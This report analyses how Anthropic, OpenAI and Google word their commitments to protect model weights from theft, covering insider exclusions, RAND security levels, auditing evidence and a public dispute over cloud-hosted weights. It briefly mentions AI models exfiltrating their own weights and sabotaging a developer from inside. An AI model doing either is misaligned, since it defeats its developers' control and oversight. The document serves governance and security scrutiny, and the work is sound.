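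### What remains in version 3

Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic is no longer bound by any of the measures in section 4.2. In its log entries for versions 3.0 to 3.3, Anthropic names no control for protecting weights.

A log of changes doesn't list everything in the policy, so readers can't use it to determine which of the old measures, if any, Anthropic still names there. Two-party control could remain in the policy, appear in the non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap or exist only in Anthropic's internal rules. The difference matters to an auditor because a missing approval may break a commitment if two-party control is in the policy, but falls short of a goal if it is only in the Roadmap. If it is only in internal rules, the public may never learn that the rule existed.

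### OpenAI's security appendix

OpenAI lists its security controls in an appendix titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments" and warns that the examples there are not "a definitive checklist". But the part on security opens with binding language: "We will require the following practices for High capability models".

The binding reading is probably right. OpenAI uses "will require" only in the security part of the appendix. In the other two parts, on malicious users and misaligned models, it offers "possible examples" of safeguards it "could consider". The main text also refers to the security part for the standard that every High model has to meet, and that standard would have no definite content if the practices were only examples. OpenAI could still cite the title to argue that they are only examples, and anyone accusing it of a breach would first have to rebut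 that argument.

On the binding reading, OpenAI requires 16 practices under six headings. Their wording varies a good deal in how much it leaves open.

| OpenAI's heading | Required and specific enough to look for | Required but loosely worded | Softened by "may" or "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and risk management | Reports to OpenAI's leadership on internal and external assessments of controls | Comprehensive threat models; regular reviews and updates; use of the models to decide where controls are needed | None |
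| Defence in depth | Physical and data-centre security, network segmentation, workload isolation, data encryption | Several overlapping layers; "Zero Trust principles"; hardware-backed security for critical resources | None |
| Access management | Multi-factor authentication, company-managed devices, logging and review of access | Access limited to what each job needs; regular audits of access | Additional approvals for access ("may") |
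| Secure development and supply chain | Authorisation, documentation, testing and approval of all changes before deployment | Code analysis, security reviews and penetration tests; "reputable" suppliers and continuous vetting of them | Approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure; records of changes; procedures for undoing them ("should") |
| Operational security | Continuous monitoring of logs, with staff on call at all hours | "Consistent" patching; attack exercises; encouragement of outside researchers to report flaws | None |
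| Auditing and transparency | None | Regular outside audits; periodic public summaries; management oversight | None |

*Zero Trust* means that a system checks every user and device each time, even when they are already inside the company's network. OpenAI says it will "embrace" these principles, which is hard to test. The wording is much firmer for *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Employees "must" use it, on managed devices that meet a security baseline, so an auditor could identify a login from a personal laptop with only a password as a breach.

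The requirement on access to models matters most for theft, but it is less certain. OpenAI says that access "must be strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals". The first phrase is binding but doesn't specify a limit, and the second is optional, so OpenAI could let one authorised person copy the weights without anyone else's approval and still comply. Its clause on changes to critical infrastructure is a little stronger, because it says several people "should" approve them. That "should" appears under "We will require", so OpenAI may have meant it to be binding, but requirements are not usually written with "should".

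OpenAI never uses the word "weights" in this part of the appendix. It refers to access to "systems and data" and to "models". Such access could mean running a model, changing it or copying its weights file, and a complete log of everyone who ran the model would not necessarily show who copied its weights. OpenAI could fix this by saying that the access rules apply to every stored copy of the weights. It also gives no interval for the "regular" reviews and no deadline for patches, so it could take six months to fix a known flaw and still say that it was patching consistently.

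The list covers models at the High level. OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* and said it required stronger safeguards, so the 16 practices are presumably a minimum for Astra. OpenAI may also change the list in the framework rewrite that Constantin reported.

### Google's examples

Google names six measures for Security Level 2+ and promises none of them, because it introduces the list with "may include, for example". The measures are:

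- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- a rule that systems must process untrusted inputs in *sandboxes*, which are isolated environments
- exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

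Google could use none of the six and still say it had reached the level by other means. It also expects the concrete measures for every level to "evolve substantially".

Google's list is also less closely tied to weights than Anthropic's. Reviewing training data helps detect tampering with a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying it. The measures aimed most directly at copying appear only at Google's higher levels, and only in footnotes. Level 3 "may include" measures to prevent unilateral access and data exfiltration, and level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights and harden data centres. The footnotes give the purposes of these measures but don't specify the measures themselves.

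Google makes firmer statements elsewhere. It says that it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations", but it doesn't name a specific control that could be checked. It also says that its security infrastructure is subject to penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in. This is specific enough to check, but it sets no frequency, so one test in five years would satisfy it.

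Google's framework mentions background checks twice. In the list for level 2+, they are only an example. But Google also relies on "baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)" to explain why it needs no further measures against misuse by insiders, which implies that the checks are already happening. An auditor who found that an employee with sensitive access had never been checked couldn't show a breach of level 2+, but could say that Google had described its baseline inaccurately.

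### Why developers leave details out

Developers keep their public lists vague for two main reasons. The first is that attackers read them. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had kept its descriptions at a high level to balance transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. The second is that specific measures go out of date. Google says it expects its measures to change for this reason, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for making its policy less prescriptive.

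Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. If Anthropic published its limit on outbound data, a thief would know how slowly to copy the weights, and a map of its honeypots would make them useless. But developers can usually say that a control exists without revealing such details. Anthropic said publicly that it planned to use fake weights, which may even help, since a thief who finds a set of weights now has to wonder whether it is real. It also explained two-party control almost step by step. Disclosure carries some risk, since an attacker who knows about the outbound limit may look for a disk to steal instead. Anthropic evidently accepted this risk, and Amazon went further by naming its encryption standard.

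Secrecy also can't explain the word "may", which mainly protects Google's freedom to do something else. Google has already told attackers that it might run background checks and hunt for intruders. Changing "may include" to "will include" would tell them little more, but it would give an auditor six controls to check.

That freedom has some value. The outbound limit, which Anthropic presented in May 2025 as its most unusual control, was not on the October 2024 list. A policy that fixed that list as the complete set of measures would have lacked it within seven months. Two-party control has been much more stable. Anthropic discussed it in a July 2023 post, planned it in October 2024 and reported it as working in May 2025. So change is a convincing reason to keep that freedom for experimental measures, but a rather weak one for established measures such as encryption, hardware keys and approval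 by a second person.

A developer could promise the established measures but keep the right to replace any of them with something at least as strong, provided that it announced the change. An auditor would then have to compare the strength of two measures only when the developer replaced one with the other.

### The controls side by side

The table shows how firmly each company has committed to the main controls. Anthropic's column covers version 2.2 of its policy, the October 2024 list and the activation report, so "promised" and "expected" describe its position before it rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI's column is based on the assumption that its security appendix is binding.

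| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Evidence an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person approves access to weights | Planned; reported | Possible ("may") | Illustrated, at level 3 | Approvals matched against the storage systems' own access records |
| Access expires automatically | Planned; reported | Not named | Not named | All current permissions, with their expiry times |
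| Multi-factor authentication | Reported, with hardware keys | Promised | Not named | Login settings, exceptions and a sample of logins |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Expected; planned for every endpoint; reported | Not named, though managed devices are promised | Not named | Device inventory matched against the devices enforcing the rule |
| Encryption | Expected; reported | Promised | Not named | Settings for every store of weights, and who holds the keys |
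| Limit on outbound data | Reported as preliminary | Not named | Illustrated as a purpose, at level 3 | The limit, the exceptions and a test transfer |
| Approval of code and system changes | Planned; reported, with extra reviews for some changes | Promised for all changes; several approvers only a "should" | Not named | A sample of changes with their approvals and signatures |
| Decoys for intruders | Promised as "traps"; fake weights planned; honeypots reported | Not named | Not named | A confidential list of decoys and a test of their alarms |
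| Monitoring and response | Monitoring promised; central logging reported | Promised, with staff on call at all hours | Illustrated | Staff rotas, and alerts with response times |
| Background checks | Not named | Not named | Illustrated; described elsewhere as a baseline control | Dates of checks for everyone with sensitive access |
| Simulated attacks | Expected; planned; reported | Promised, with no interval | Advanced exercises illustrated; penetration testing stated as practice | Test reports, what the testers could reach, and proof of repairs |
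| Share of staff in security | 5–10% expected; 5.2% reported | Not named | Not named | A list of the people counted, with their duties and hours |

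## References to RAND's security levels

When Google recommends "security level 3" for a model, it seems to be citing a published standard. Whether outsiders could hold Google to that standard depends on which part of RAND's report Google means.

For each security level, RAND (2024) gives a *goal*, which is an outcome standard defined by the kind of attacker the security should stop, and a *benchmark*, which is mostly a list of specific measures for stopping them. The goal of SL3 is a system that can "likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates and insiders. RAND's examples of these attackers include world-famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The SL3 benchmark includes every measure from SL1 and SL2 and adds about 40 more, such as decoys for intruders and frequent sweeps of the premises.

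RAND based the benchmarks on interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways of attacking a system to get its weights and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each group of attackers. It then put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters, and revised the lists with the experts. A benchmark is therefore an informed estimate of what it takes to reach the goal. The experts mostly agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

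RAND calls the measures the estimated "minimum requirements" for each level, but also says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A missing measure is therefore a reason to doubt that a company has reached the level, but not proof that it hasn't.

### How Google's wording changed

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) used its own scale of security levels and gave a rough RAND equivalent for all but the lowest.

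| Google DeepMind's level in 2024 | Main protection | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1 | Locked-down storage for models; development models kept apart from production models | 3.5 |
| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, except for a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Developers who can reach the weights alone must do so from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations | 4 |
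| 4 | Staff generally cannot reach the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval | 5 |

An auditor could have checked many of these measures, for example by looking for anyone who had opened the weights from an ordinary laptop. But Google DeepMind said only that they "may be applied", and it hadn't yet decided which level each capability threshold would require.

The RAND equivalents were also rough. Level 1's RAND equivalent is 3.5, in the middle of the range for the stricter level 2, and RAND's published scale has no half levels. This may be because Google DeepMind was working from a draft, or from the interim report that RAND published in 2023. Version 1.0 came out on 17 May 2024, and *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), the RAND newsletter announcing the finished report, followed on 30 May.

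In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google dropped its own scale and recommended a RAND level for each misuse and AI research threshold. In the paragraph introducing these levels, it said that it was referring to RAND's "security principles" and not to the benchmarks. The main text of version 1.0 contains no such limit, so Google introduced it when it first attached RAND levels to thresholds, and has kept it since. With version 2.0, auditors gained thresholds with recommended levels but lost the specific measures in version 1.0, which no threshold had required.

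In version 3.0, Google moved the limit to a footnote and changed "principles" to "goals and principles". This was a small improvement, because a RAND goal specifies which attacker the security should stop, while a principle such as having several layers of defence doesn't. Google also shortened the recommendation in its table of thresholds from "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" in version 2.0 to "Security level 2", with the words "generally aligned" now in the footnote.

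Google kept that footnote word for word in version 3.1, where it is footnote 6. Version 3.1 was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's public list in late July 2026.

| Version | Misuse thresholds | AI that substantially accelerates AI progress | AI that automates AI research | What Google takes from RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No level assigned | No level assigned | No level assigned | Approximate equivalents for its own levels |
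| 2.0 (February 2025) | 2 | 3 | 4 | Principles, not benchmarks |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | 2 | 3 | 4 | Goals and principles, not benchmarks |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | 2+ | 3 | 4 | Goals and principles, not benchmarks |

In version 3.1, Google also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could do significant but not severe harm. It does not recommend a security level for these.

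Every version of Google's framework that assigns security levels presents them as recommendations. Google describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says that the field as a whole "must" take on level 4. The recommendations still have some force, because reaching the recommended level is one way for a model to pass Google's test of acceptable risk.

RAND's scale also fits the AI research thresholds less well than the misuse thresholds. Google acknowledges that RAND didn't design the scale specifically for this case, but uses it as what Google says is the most useful reference available. RAND's attacker groups are all people or organisations, so none of its security levels specifies how well a system should resist a model that tries to exfiltrate itself.

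### What level 2+ adds

The goal of RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at this level. Google added level 2+ to address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

However, RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop much the same attackers, so a system that could "likely thwart" them would already have met the goal of SL3. Google treats 2+ as weaker than level 3, so 2+ must require less than that, but Google doesn't explain how much less. It says only that the added measures are "designed to address risks" from these attackers. Footnote 6 doesn't clarify this, because it defines "security level N" as security generally aligned with RAND's level N, and RAND has no level 2+.

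An intermediate level could still make sense. RAND put insiders and criminal groups in the same category because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, but the measures overlap only in part, so a company could reasonably defend against insiders first and the strongest criminal groups later. It would need to say which insiders it expected to stop, because an employee who can read the weights is much easier to stop than an administrator who can switch off the logs.

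In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the team at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes the new level 2+ as a stronger standard at a time when companies increasingly recognise the threat from insiders, but criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Both points seem right. Level 2+ probably asks more of Google's security team than level 2 did, but an outsider can't check the extra part because Google hasn't set a goal for it or listed the measures it must include.

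### An example of a missing measure

Suppose an AI company says its security is "generally aligned" with SL3, but an auditor finds that 300 researchers can open the weights files directly. Under the SL3 benchmark, authorised users should work with the weights only through software that makes copying them harder. This gap matters because RAND describes hardening that software as a critical part of the defence against insiders.

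If the company had adopted the benchmark, the auditor could record a failure. But if it has adopted only RAND's goals, as Google has, it can reply that it never promised this measure. It may add that it stops insiders in another way, perhaps by requiring a second person's approval and limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the auditor thinks these controls are slightly weaker than RAND's measure, the company can point to the word "generally". To record a failure, the auditor would then have to show that insiders could probably steal the weights, which is much harder than showing that a piece of software is missing.

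Google's framework contains little more that the auditor could check. It mentions "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is close to RAND's measure, but only as an example after "such as".

The company in this example could claim alignment with a RAND security level whether or not the claim was true. It might let researchers open the weight files only in a room with no network connection, where guards search everyone on the way out, or it might have left the weights exposed. A reader of its framework couldn't tell which.

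The company could omit any other measure on the list, such as decoys, an insider threat programme or attack exercises by an outside team, and again claim to have something just as good. Since "generally aligned" sets no limit on the number of missing measures, the auditor could find ten gaps and still have no agreed basis for calling the claim of alignment false.

### The defence of using goals alone

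Google has a good case for leaving out the benchmarks, partly because RAND advises against treating them as binding rules. In footnote 6, Google quotes RAND's statement that the benchmarks should inform security teams' decisions "rather than supersede them".

RAND also has sound reasons for this advice. Companies' systems differ, so a measure that is essential at one company may be pointless at another. The experts disagreed about some of the measures, especially at the higher levels, and RAND expected to need to correct the lists over time. For example, SL4 includes *confidential computing*, which protects data while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024, RAND thought this would be a major improvement but was not yet ready for production. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework may shift attention from a company's particular needs to predefined requirements.

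The strongest argument for Google's wording is that a goal can require more than a checklist does. A company could have every SL3 measure in place and still miss the goal, because a criminal group could get in through a supplier that everyone had overlooked. Under its wording, Google at least could not excuse such a failure by pointing to a completed list.

Google shouldn't treat the benchmarks as law, but these points don't justify ignoring them when it states what it has promised. RAND wrote the benchmarks because companies that set their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security needs. It considered this a problem where a company's security matters to the rest of society, and it wanted outsiders to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. It also offered the levels as a rough blueprint for frameworks like Google's. A company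 that keeps the goals without the benchmarks loses most of this benefit.

A middle course is to use the benchmark as a list of questions. Google could tell an auditor in confidence whether it has each of the roughly 40 measures that SL3 adds, a substitute, or neither. It could still reject any measure it thought unsuitable, but it would have to give a reason, which the auditor could assess.

### Evidence that a company has missed the goal

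The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that a company has met its security goal. RAND notes that most advanced persistent hacking groups go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The best substitute is an attack exercise. The SL3 benchmark includes one by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team also tests what insiders could do. If it reaches the weights using only methods available to the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, the company has probably missed the goal. RAND identified eight attack methods that are probably feasible only for more capable groups, so success with one of these would not show that the company fell short of SL3.

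Failed attacks show less. Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If three attempts all fail, $p$ could still be as high as 63%, since three failures would then have a 5% chance of happening. By the same 5% threshold, $p$ could still be about 14% after 20 failures. Real exercises aren't independent, since the company repairs the weaknesses that each team finds, so these figures are only a rough guide.

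The phrase "likely thwart" is ambiguous because RAND doesn't specify in its definition of SL3 whether "likely" applies to one attempt or to all the attempts in a year. A system that stops 95% of attempts will "likely thwart" any single one, but by the same formula, if 20 groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A company that adopted the goal would have to choose one of these meanings before anyone could tell whether it had missed the goal.

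An auditor may also find a clear route to the weights that nobody has used yet, such as a forgotten copy on a server that any contractor can read. Good security elsewhere doesn't make up for this, because, as RAND points out, different kinds of attack can reach the weights independently. This is probably the most useful evidence short of a theft. An auditor can demonstrate the route in an afternoon, and the company can't easily argue that a system with such a copy would "likely thwart" a disgruntled employee.

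A near miss, in which the security team stops an intruder who has already reached the servers that hold the weights, is weaker evidence. The company can say that its defences worked, but an auditor would want to know whether the team caught the intruder through routine monitoring or by luck.

Several missing benchmark measures also count as evidence, even if the company never promised them. RAND says the benchmarks can show whether a company "consistently falls short" of experts' expectations or reaches similar goals in a slightly different way. Ten missing measures with no substitutes would be hard to explain as a different way of reaching the same goals, though a single one with a good substitute would not.

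Almost all this evidence is inside the company, and Google's framework doesn't commit the company to publishing its penetration test results. The public therefore has almost no way to find out that Google has missed one of RAND's goals unless someone steals the weights and the theft becomes known.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI refer to outside standards

Anthropic's old requirement to extend industry-standard security frameworks as needed was looser than Google's wording, because it let Anthropic decide what was needed. Anthropic later cited RAND's view of SL5 as a reason for rewriting its policy. That was a claim about how difficult SL5 is to reach, so it doesn't give an auditor a standard for measuring Anthropic's own security.

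OpenAI aligns its controls with general standards, including ISO 27001, against which independent bodies can certify a company. RAND set up no such scheme for its levels, so a certificate would be easier to check than a claim to have reached SL3, although "aligning" with a standard doesn't require a company to get one. But a certificate wouldn't show that OpenAI could keep its weights from a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, whereas RAND's goals specify which attackers a company should be able to stop.

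## Attackers the commitments leave out

A *scope exclusion* is a statement that a company can meet its standard without defending against certain attackers. If someone steals a model, an auditor therefore has to check whether the company had promised to stop that kind of attacker. Anthropic wrote the most detailed exclusions of the three companies, in its ASL-3 Security Standard. That standard is no longer in force, but its exclusions started a long public argument over whether Anthropic was keeping its promise, and much of the argument was about the meaning of "insider".

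### Anthropic's lists

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers it meant.

| Attacker | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
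| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new method of attack or through an insider | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws | No |
| Employees who pose a "basic" insider risk | Yes |
| Insiders who are "sophisticated" or work for a state | No |

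Whether Anthropic's commitment covered a state's hackers depended on their method. It covered them if they sent the same malicious email to 10,000 companies and an Anthropic employee opened it, but not if they wrote the email for one Anthropic engineer. Anthropic didn't say whether it covered hackers who began with the mass email, noticed whose computer they had reached and then tailored the rest of the attack.

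Anthropic excludes about ten non-state groups based on their capabilities, not the method they use in a particular attack. Read literally, this means a group capable of exploiting an unknown flaw would be out of scope even if it got in with a stolen password. Anthropic didn't name the groups, so an auditor couldn't check whether a particular group was one of them. The number helps a little, because Anthropic could hardly have put 50 groups in this category.

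Anthropic excluded these states and groups because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The tests were meant to show that the model was well short of the next thresholds, one of which was giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. If a model came close to that threshold, that reason would no longer apply, and Anthropic expected such a model to need the stricter ASL-4 standard.

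### Scope in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced version 3.3 on 8 July 2026. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". The passage doesn't repeat the old lists of attackers, so it is unclear whether the old exclusions still apply.

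In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic now defines the scope mainly by the harm that could follow from a theft.

| What the model can do | What a developer should argue convincingly | Security this would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Theft won't make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" |
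| Replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | The same for well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, including AI | The same for any team, including those that leading states support, and for malicious insiders | Roughly SL4, plus controls on staff up to and including the chief executive |

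Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unconditionally on its own. It expects to meet those in the first row continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

The wording in the first row is close to Anthropic's old baseline. Under version 2.2, even models below every threshold needed security that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic's own plan is stronger than its recommendation here because it includes keeping the ASL-3 protections.

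Version 2.2 left out attacks by the employees with the most access, but Anthropic now recommends, as the last row shows, that a company be able to restrain even its chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff.

Version 3.4 also adds an exclusion at the two higher thresholds, where a developer should base its security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible safety regime. Companies within such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. An auditor would therefore have to judge whether a regime was credible before deciding whether a rival company was in scope. The reference to leading states is hard to reconcile with SL4, which RAND doesn't expect to stop the most capable states in their top-priority operations.

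### Footnote 11

In version 2.2, Anthropic attached footnote 11 to the words "internal employees". It promised "robust controls" against basic insider risk and excluded sophisticated insider risk. These names suggest a difference in skill, but Anthropic defined both by access:

- A *basic* risk comes from an insider with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights.
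- A *sophisticated* risk comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or "can request time-limited access".

Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" here depends on access to the weights rather than skill. A new researcher who knows nothing about hacking but could copy the weights with one command would count as sophisticated, while a salesperson who used to break into banks would be a basic risk. There is some logic to this, because the researcher is harder to stop, but many readers would probably take the exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" to mean only a few highly skilled spies.

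The definitions also overlap. An employee who has no access today but may request it fits both, so Anthropic has both promised to guard against this person and excluded them. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees:

| Access to systems that process weights | Employees | Fits "basic" | Fits "sophisticated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent access | 60 | No | Yes |
| Temporary access now, and may request more | 40 | No | Yes |
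| No access now, but may request it | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| No access, and may not request it | 600 | Yes | No |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 400 |

The totals add up to 1,300 because 300 people fall under both the promise and the exclusion. The company has excluded 100 employees if the promise takes priority for those 300, and 400 if the exclusion does. A theft by any of the 300 would count as a failure to meet the standard only if the promise takes priority.

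Anthropic probably intended the second reading, since it would have had little reason to mention people who can request access unless it meant to exclude them. But it also justified the exclusion by saying that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, which is easier to believe if the exclusion covers 100 out of 1,000 people than if it covers 400.

Better access control makes the overlap larger. Under Anthropic's two-party system, employees request temporary access. An engineer who switches from permanent access to requesting it moves from the first row of the table to the third, where both definitions apply. Anthropic could have removed the overlap by defining a basic risk as an insider who neither has access nor can request it.

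Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unintended ambiguities by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. An outside auditor could point out the overlap, but Anthropic would decide how to interpret it.

### The change of 14 May 2025

The earlier footnote made a much narrower exclusion. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. In its log of updates, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

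Four invented thefts show what the revision changed.

| Theft | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang breaks in with a stolen password | In scope | In scope |
| A salesperson without access tricks a colleague into copying the weights | In scope | In scope |
| A researcher with permanent access copies the weights to sell them | Probably in scope | Out of scope |
| A foreign intelligence agency recruits an office cleaner | Unclear | Out of scope |

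The last case was unclear under version 2.1 because the main text already excluded states that targeted Anthropic through "insider compromise", while the footnote excluded a state's recruits only if they were highly sophisticated. So the revision probably changed little for foreign agents, but it changed far more for employees who had access and acted for themselves or for a criminal group.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required the standard. For CBRN weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any topic, was more likely to lead to this than a theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. For AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it was worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company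 from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

Critics objected to the timing, which they took as a sign that Anthropic could not meet the earlier wording. If so, version 2.1 would have required it to find equally strong temporary measures or, failing that, delete the weights. Anthropic therefore had a motive to narrow the standard before it applied. But the dates also fit a less suspicious explanation. A company about to certify its security has to compare the text with its defences line by line, and may then notice that the text requires something the company considers unnecessary. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but an auditor could have done so by examining Anthropic's controls on staff as they stood on 13 May.

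The reason about AI research is the less convincing of the two. If theft matters so little at that threshold, it is odd that Anthropic required a standard against theft there. Anthropic may have wanted the standard for other benefits, since controls that stop people from tampering with a model may also make sabotage by an AI system harder. But those controls would have to restrain people with access, whom Anthropic had just excluded.

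### Could the cloud providers take the weights?

Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of Claude's weights are therefore in buildings that other companies control. On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of version 2.2. The argument has five premises:

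1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. None of Anthropic's exclusions covers these teams.
3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many ordinary data centres, so copies of the weights are there.
4. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved, its espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, for example, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of Claude started on a different machine.
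5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.

If all five are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against some of the attackers it had listed.

Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, given the risk, at about 6%. He argues that Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, without limiting the promise to attackers with a strong motive. He is right about that, but Anthropic promised to be protected against "most attackers' attempts". It could perhaps have failed against three unusually well-placed teams and still have met that wording, although the list of attackers in scope would then mean rather little.

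The third premise is well supported on location, because the cloud companies publish the regions where customers can use Claude. Habryka had less evidence for the fourth. He guessed that Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras in the data centres or access logs that the hosts couldn't alter.

One commenter raised a technical objection to the fifth premise, saying that Amazon had designed its Nitro System, which runs its cloud servers, so that no Amazon employee can reach customers' data, whatever their privileges. NCC Group, a security company, had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The commenter added that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to what is on it. A reply cited the long history of successful attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware. It also cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what data centres would need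 to resist such attacks. Habryka took the paper as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used didn't yet have all of it. The NCC Group review is good evidence that a single dishonest technician at Amazon couldn't reach customers' data. It is weaker evidence that Amazon couldn't do so if it decided to attack its own hardware, and it doesn't cover Google or Microsoft.

#### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

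Most of the argument was about the second premise. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deployed Claude, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. His colleague Holden Karnofsky answered that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the 14 May change.

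These answers are compatible, but they lead to different tests. An auditor has to find out whether the cloud providers' espionage teams could get the weights if those teams are in scope, but not if they count as sophisticated insiders, who are excluded.

Karnofsky based his reading on the definition of an insider threat published by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category because they are all hard to defend against and a company already has reasons to vet them and keep their number small. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. A commenter who searched RAND's report for the word found that it almost always referred to employees, though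 one passage seemed to include other people.

The text of version 2.2 favours Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", which is an odd place to exclude another company's staff. A separate clause on partners required Anthropic to document how all relevant models would meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". That clause would make little sense if Anthropic had thought the standard applied only to its own environment.

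Karnofsky later narrowed his reading, saying he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He said that even after asking around, he wasn't sure why Anthropic had written "systems that process model weights". On his narrower reading, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to handle the weights is not a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he wasn't confident. Habryka thought many such managers could do it.

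The two sides ended with a factual disagreement that an auditor could investigate. The auditor could reasonably start with the clause on partners, because it is a process duty and the auditor could ask for the document covering each host. But a complete set of documents would show only that Anthropic had explained how its partners would meet the standard. To learn whether the partners met it, the auditor would have to find out who holds the encryption keys, whether the weights are ever unencrypted in a machine's memory, and whether the host can change the logs without Anthropic noticing. A test attack by a team acting as the host's own staff would be better evidence, but the host would have to agree to it.

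The public cannot do any of this. Clinton may well have been right that the protections were adequate, but outsiders could only rely on his statement.

Habryka's post and its comments also suggest that Anthropic could easily have fixed the wording by openly excluding major cloud providers, choosing a different word from "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version, but Anthropic replaced the whole policy instead. He also thought that security against most opportunistic attackers was enough at this level of capability, which is close to what Anthropic now recommends for its first threshold.

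### Google's reasons and OpenAI's silence

Anthropic excluded some capable thieves because the model would be of little use to them. Google reaches a similar conclusion for CBRN models, but its reason is that the people who would find the model most useful are unlikely to be capable thieves. In particular, it reasons that they don't pose a threat at the level of RAND's OC3 group, which includes cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

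Google argues here for modest security without excluding terrorists from scope. If a poorly funded terrorist group stole the weights, the theft would refute Google's argument and suggest that Google had missed the goal of the security level it recommends. The argument is hard to test before a theft, though, because it is a prediction about what other people can do.

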